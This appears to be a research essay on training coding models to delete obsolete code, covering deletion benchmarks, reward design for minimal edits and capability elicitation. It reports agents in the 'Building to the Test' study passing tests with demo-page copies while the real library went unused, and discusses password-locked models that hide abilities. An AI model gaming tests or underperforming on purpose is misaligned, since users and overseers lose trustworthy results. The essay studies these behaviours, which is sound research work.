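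Between the first version and the second, the model became more willing or able to remove the whole target, and perhaps a little better at stopping there. The first version removed the whole target on 19.6% of tasks, and a third of those edits were clean. The second removed it on 33.5% of tasks, and 41% of those edits were clean. Ebrahimi and colleagues are therefore slightly too negative when they say that the training didn't teach the model where to stop, although the second version still failed on 86% of tasks.

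CanItDelete is also a favorable test for this training, because its problems and the training examples came from very similar processes. The training data excluded the benchmark's own problems but could still have included other edits from the same projects.

### Why did the SWE-bench score rise?

The most surprising result is the increase of 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, about 27 more bugs fixed out of 500. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute it to the model getting better at deleting code. They point out that developers deleted code in 377 of the 500 tasks, while the two benchmarks where scores hardly changed don't focus on deletion.

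The 2,821 repository repairs could have raised the SWE-bench score alone without teaching the model anything about deletion. They show a stronger model exploring a project, editing several files and producing a patch that passes a test, which SWE-bench also requires. CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench involve no such exploration.

The deletion explanation also fits poorly with the researchers' argument that the benchmark's tests rarely check whether old code is gone. If a guard usually passes the tests, replacing guards with deletions shouldn't raise the score much. Deletion could help on bugs where the guard is wrong, but the researchers didn't report whether the 27 additional fixes involved deletion. They could check this by comparing the gain on the 377 tasks with the gain on the other 123, and by measuring deletion recall for both versions.

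The baseline received nothing in place of the deletion examples. A better one would have received 12,821 other edits from the same two teacher models, including 2,821 repository repairs that didn't depend on deletion. The researchers also trained each version only once and didn't report the variance, so we don't know how much two identical training runs would differ. Running the benchmarks three times reduces the noise in testing but not in training.

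### What a demonstration can teach

Suppose one training example contains the online shop's original `amount_due` function, a request to remove the spring offer, and the correct result. Training on it could change a model's preference, so that it deletes code when asked to remove something instead of adding a switch such as `offer_active`. It could also improve the model's skill at identifying what to delete. In this example, `offer_from = 50` has to go because only the offer uses it, while `return total + 4` has to stay.

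The pilot's examples could have taught the model both the ability to delete code and a preference for doing so, so we can't infer from the higher score which one it lacked. Calling the model "undertrained" doesn't resolve this, since a model that has seen too few examples to acquire a skill is also undertrained. The pilot is evidence against the idea that a model of this size can't learn to delete code any better.

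CanItDelete's requests also explicitly ask for deletion, so the first version scored only 6.5% even when told to delete code. The pilot didn't include the increasingly specific prompts that the researchers had given to five other models, so we don't know whether the small model could delete code when told exactly which lines to remove.

### Bringing out an ability that is known to be there

A better test would start with a model that already has the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In the programming experiments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then trained it on correct solutions to prompts without the password, to see how quickly the hidden ability came back.

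On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. When a model's abilities in both programming and mathematics were hidden, training it on correct answers in one subject generally restored its performance in the other.

A similar experiment on deletion could use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In RepoClean, this model deleted 69.7% of the old code when the prompt asked for cleanup, and much less otherwise. The cleanup request would take the place of the password. Researchers could train copies of the model on one, ten and a hundred bug reports that developers had solved by deleting code, then test them on other projects without the cleanup request. If ten examples brought deletion close to 69.7%, the model could probably already delete old code before the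 training. Slow improvement over thousands of examples would suggest that it lacked a skill, perhaps recognizing obsolete code.

Training on examples from unrelated work would better distinguish a lack of ability from a learned preference. Training a model to cut redundant passages from business reports can't teach it much about which Python code is obsolete. If it then deleted more code correctly, the training must mostly have changed how readily it deletes. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence, because the preference might be specific to code. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on examples from a subject in which the model's abilities had not been hidden did little to restore its abilities in other subjects.

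The experiment would also need a comparison group trained on the same number of ordinary repairs. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on the weak model's answers, performance still rose slightly on two of four tasks, so training can bring some improvement even when the examples contain nothing useful.

It is hard to say in advance how many examples would count as few. In an experiment with very small models, models that hid an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models that learned to hide it later. A preference learned in pretraining might likewise be harder to change than one learned in post-training. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in more complicated ways than one locked behind a password.

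Applying Donoway and colleagues' measure to the pilot's training records could provide a rough version of this test. If most of the improvement came from the first few dozen deletions, that would support the preference explanation. The result would need careful interpretation, because the model was learning from 15.9 billion tokens of other material at the same time.

### Training Codex on large refactorings

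Commercial developers also train models to restructure code. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that the company trained on large refactorings, as well as on building projects, adding features, debugging and reviewing code. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding*, GPT-5-Codex scored 51.3% on OpenAI's refactoring evaluation, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5.

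That is a large improvement on a demanding set of tasks, which come from established projects in languages including Python, Go and OCaml. One task involves changing 232 files and 3,541 lines of Gitea, a program for hosting code, to pass a variable called `ctx` through its functions.

The two scores don't show what the training changed. Refactoring was only one part of the training, and GPT-5-Codex also spent twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing and testing on the tenth of employees' requests that produced the most text. It may have finished more refactorings because it kept going longer, which would be closer to a change in disposition, or because it had become better at planning them. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how the evaluation scores a patch, so we can't tell whether leftover code lowers the score. The Gitea example mostly involves passing an extra value through the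 code, not removing anything.

OpenAI also says that GPT-5-Codex writes better code without needing long instructions about style or cleanliness, but its announcement includes no measurement of this default behavior. In CodeTaste, the later GPT-5.1 Codex Mini balanced additions with removals better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on refactorings could have contributed, though the two models differ in many other ways.

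### Why passing tests doesn't favor deletion

Developers often train coding models by reward instead of by example. A simple version with tests works like this:

1. The model receives a bug report and writes several patches.
2. A program runs the tests on each patch and gives it a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then makes above-average patches more likely and below-average patches less likely.

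In the shop example, the guard and the deletion both pass the tests. Suppose the model writes eight patches. Four add the `offer_active` guard, two delete the offer, and two fail a test. The average reward is 6/8, or 0.75. Guards and deletions all get the same score, 0.25 above the average, and each failed patch scores 0.75 below it.

Equal rewards can strengthen an existing habit. Guards were twice as common as deletions in this group, so they receive twice as much reinforcement in total. In a simple model with only these three kinds of patch, guards become more than twice as likely as deletions after the update. Real networks are more complicated, but rewarding both equally does not train them to correct the imbalance.

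This reasoning applies only when both repairs pass. On SWE-bench Verified, some of the existing tests cover the main deletion, so a reward based on them could favor it. Deletions and replacements there also passed more often than guards. Unless that is only because models used guards on harder bugs, a test-based reward would have pushed them somewhat toward deletion. Test-based reward therefore better explains why training fails to remove a habit of adding code than where the habit comes from.

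### Agents that build for the tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined what agents do when they can see test results. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 a working data table for web pages, written with the React framework. The agents had to rebuild it in another framework, Angular, as a library of parts that other programs could reuse. A suite of 222 tests operated the table through a demo page, as a user would.

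In 6 of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real libraries that passed only 148 to 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and built a library that passed 161.

Despite the high scores, the demo page in 7 of the 11 runs had its own code for at least one of four features, such as sorting or resizing columns, while the library's version was missing or unused. The researchers confirmed this by disabling the library code. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

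An unused library next to a working copy is duplicated dead code, and the tests can't detect it. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". The prompt could reduce the problem for Claude, which made no such copies in three runs when the prompt described the tests as a development aid and not the goal, but made them in two of three runs with a looser prompt. GPT-5.5 made them in every run in which it used the tests.

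Ma and colleagues conclude that the agents have the capability but lack the right disposition. The evidence is good for Claude, which passed all 222 tests with a fully used library in four runs. GPT-5.5 never did both in the same run, so the experiment doesn't show that it could. The finished models used the tests as a tool, and the tests weren't a training reward. Ma and colleagues leave open whether training on test results produced the behavior.

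### Rewarding smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues did change the reward. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to repair small bugs that they had planted in Python programs. A repair that failed the tests received −0.2, and a passing one received

$$r = 0.1 - e,$$

where $e$ is the excess editing: the share of the code's tokens that the model changed, minus the share changed by the known correct repair. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failed one.

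They compared this reward with a reward for correctness alone and with three ways of training on examples. The table gives results on kinds of bugs that weren't in the training data, and on a separate programming benchmark where the model scored 32.6% before training.

| Training method | Correct repairs | Excess editing | Programming benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate the known correct repair | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
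| Imitate the smallest of several passing repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer the smallest passing repair to the largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reward for correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | – |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model made about a quarter as much excess change with the reward for small edits as with the reward for correctness alone, and it fixed slightly more bugs. Its repairs under the correctness-only reward could therefore have been much smaller. The comparison doesn't show that rewarding only correctness causes large edits.

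The deletion pilot's results may not carry over to new kinds of task. In the first row, the model trained to imitate known repairs succeeded 93.2% of the time on the kinds of bug it had seen in training, but half as often on new kinds. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained on examples, and they measured deletion directly only on tasks much like the training data. However, their examples were other models' filtered answers, and the second row suggests that imitating such answers may generalize better.

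Zhu and colleagues describe minimal editing as a learnable preference "rather than a new coding skill", mainly because training a small add-on to the model, with the original parameters unchanged, had almost the same effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because the smallest add-on achieved much less, with an excess of 0.166. Results on real bugs in Java, a language absent from the training, are better evidence. The model changed 35 tokens per repair instead of 52, while its success rate stayed at about 7%, so it could evidently make smaller edits without getting better at fixing the bugs.

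### A small edit can be the wrong one

Rewarding small edits could make the problem with old code worse. The body of the shop's original function has 14 tokens. The maintainer's repair removes 10 of them, a change of 10/14, or 0.71. The `offer_active` guard adds 8 tokens, for a total of 22, which is a smaller change of 8/22, or 0.36.

If the maintainer's repair is the reference, its excess is zero and its reward is 0.1. The guard's excess is 0.36 − 0.71 = −0.35, so its reward is 0.45. The model would learn to prefer the guard even though the reference is a deletion. This was less likely in Zhu and colleagues' training, where each correct repair only reversed one to ten small planted bugs.

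*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) uses a related reward that needs no reference solution. It penalizes correct repairs according to how much they change the original code, but only once the model solves a given problem often enough, so that the penalty doesn't keep the model from learning to solve the problem. However, this penalty could also favor adding a short guard over removing a long obsolete block.

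Training could instead reward the simplicity of the finished program rather than the size of the change. The maintainer's version of `amount_due` has no branches, while the guarded version has two. But when Zhu and colleagues added a complexity measure to their reward, the model's repairs became larger and no simpler. They suspect that the measure was too coarse for small, local repairs. Their tasks contained no obsolete branches, so the experiment didn't test whether the measure would encourage deletion.

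### Tasks that require a different answer

Developers can also add training tasks that reward the model for making no edit. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that coding agents make needless edits because their training tasks nearly always require a change. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the correct response is to edit nothing in 13,749 of 65,914 examples, or about 21%. The model receives a reward of 1 if its response passes the validation checks and 0 otherwise. This model suggests edits inside a programmer's editor, where unwanted suggestions are a constant nuisance, so its training may not be typical of coding agents.

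For deletion, the equivalent would be tasks whose tests fail until the obsolete code is removed. Ebrahimi and colleagues already have tests that fail before a deletion and pass after it for the 2,821 repository repairs, but used them to select examples, not as a reward. The tests would also have to catch the deletion of code that is still needed, or the model could learn to remove too much.

Such a reward can work only if the model sometimes deletes the code during training. Greenblatt and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers recovered most of a locked model's programming ability but worked much less well in mathematics, where the model rarely answered correctly. Current models would probably delete code often enough to learn from the reward, since they already remove obsolete code unasked in many of their bug fixes.
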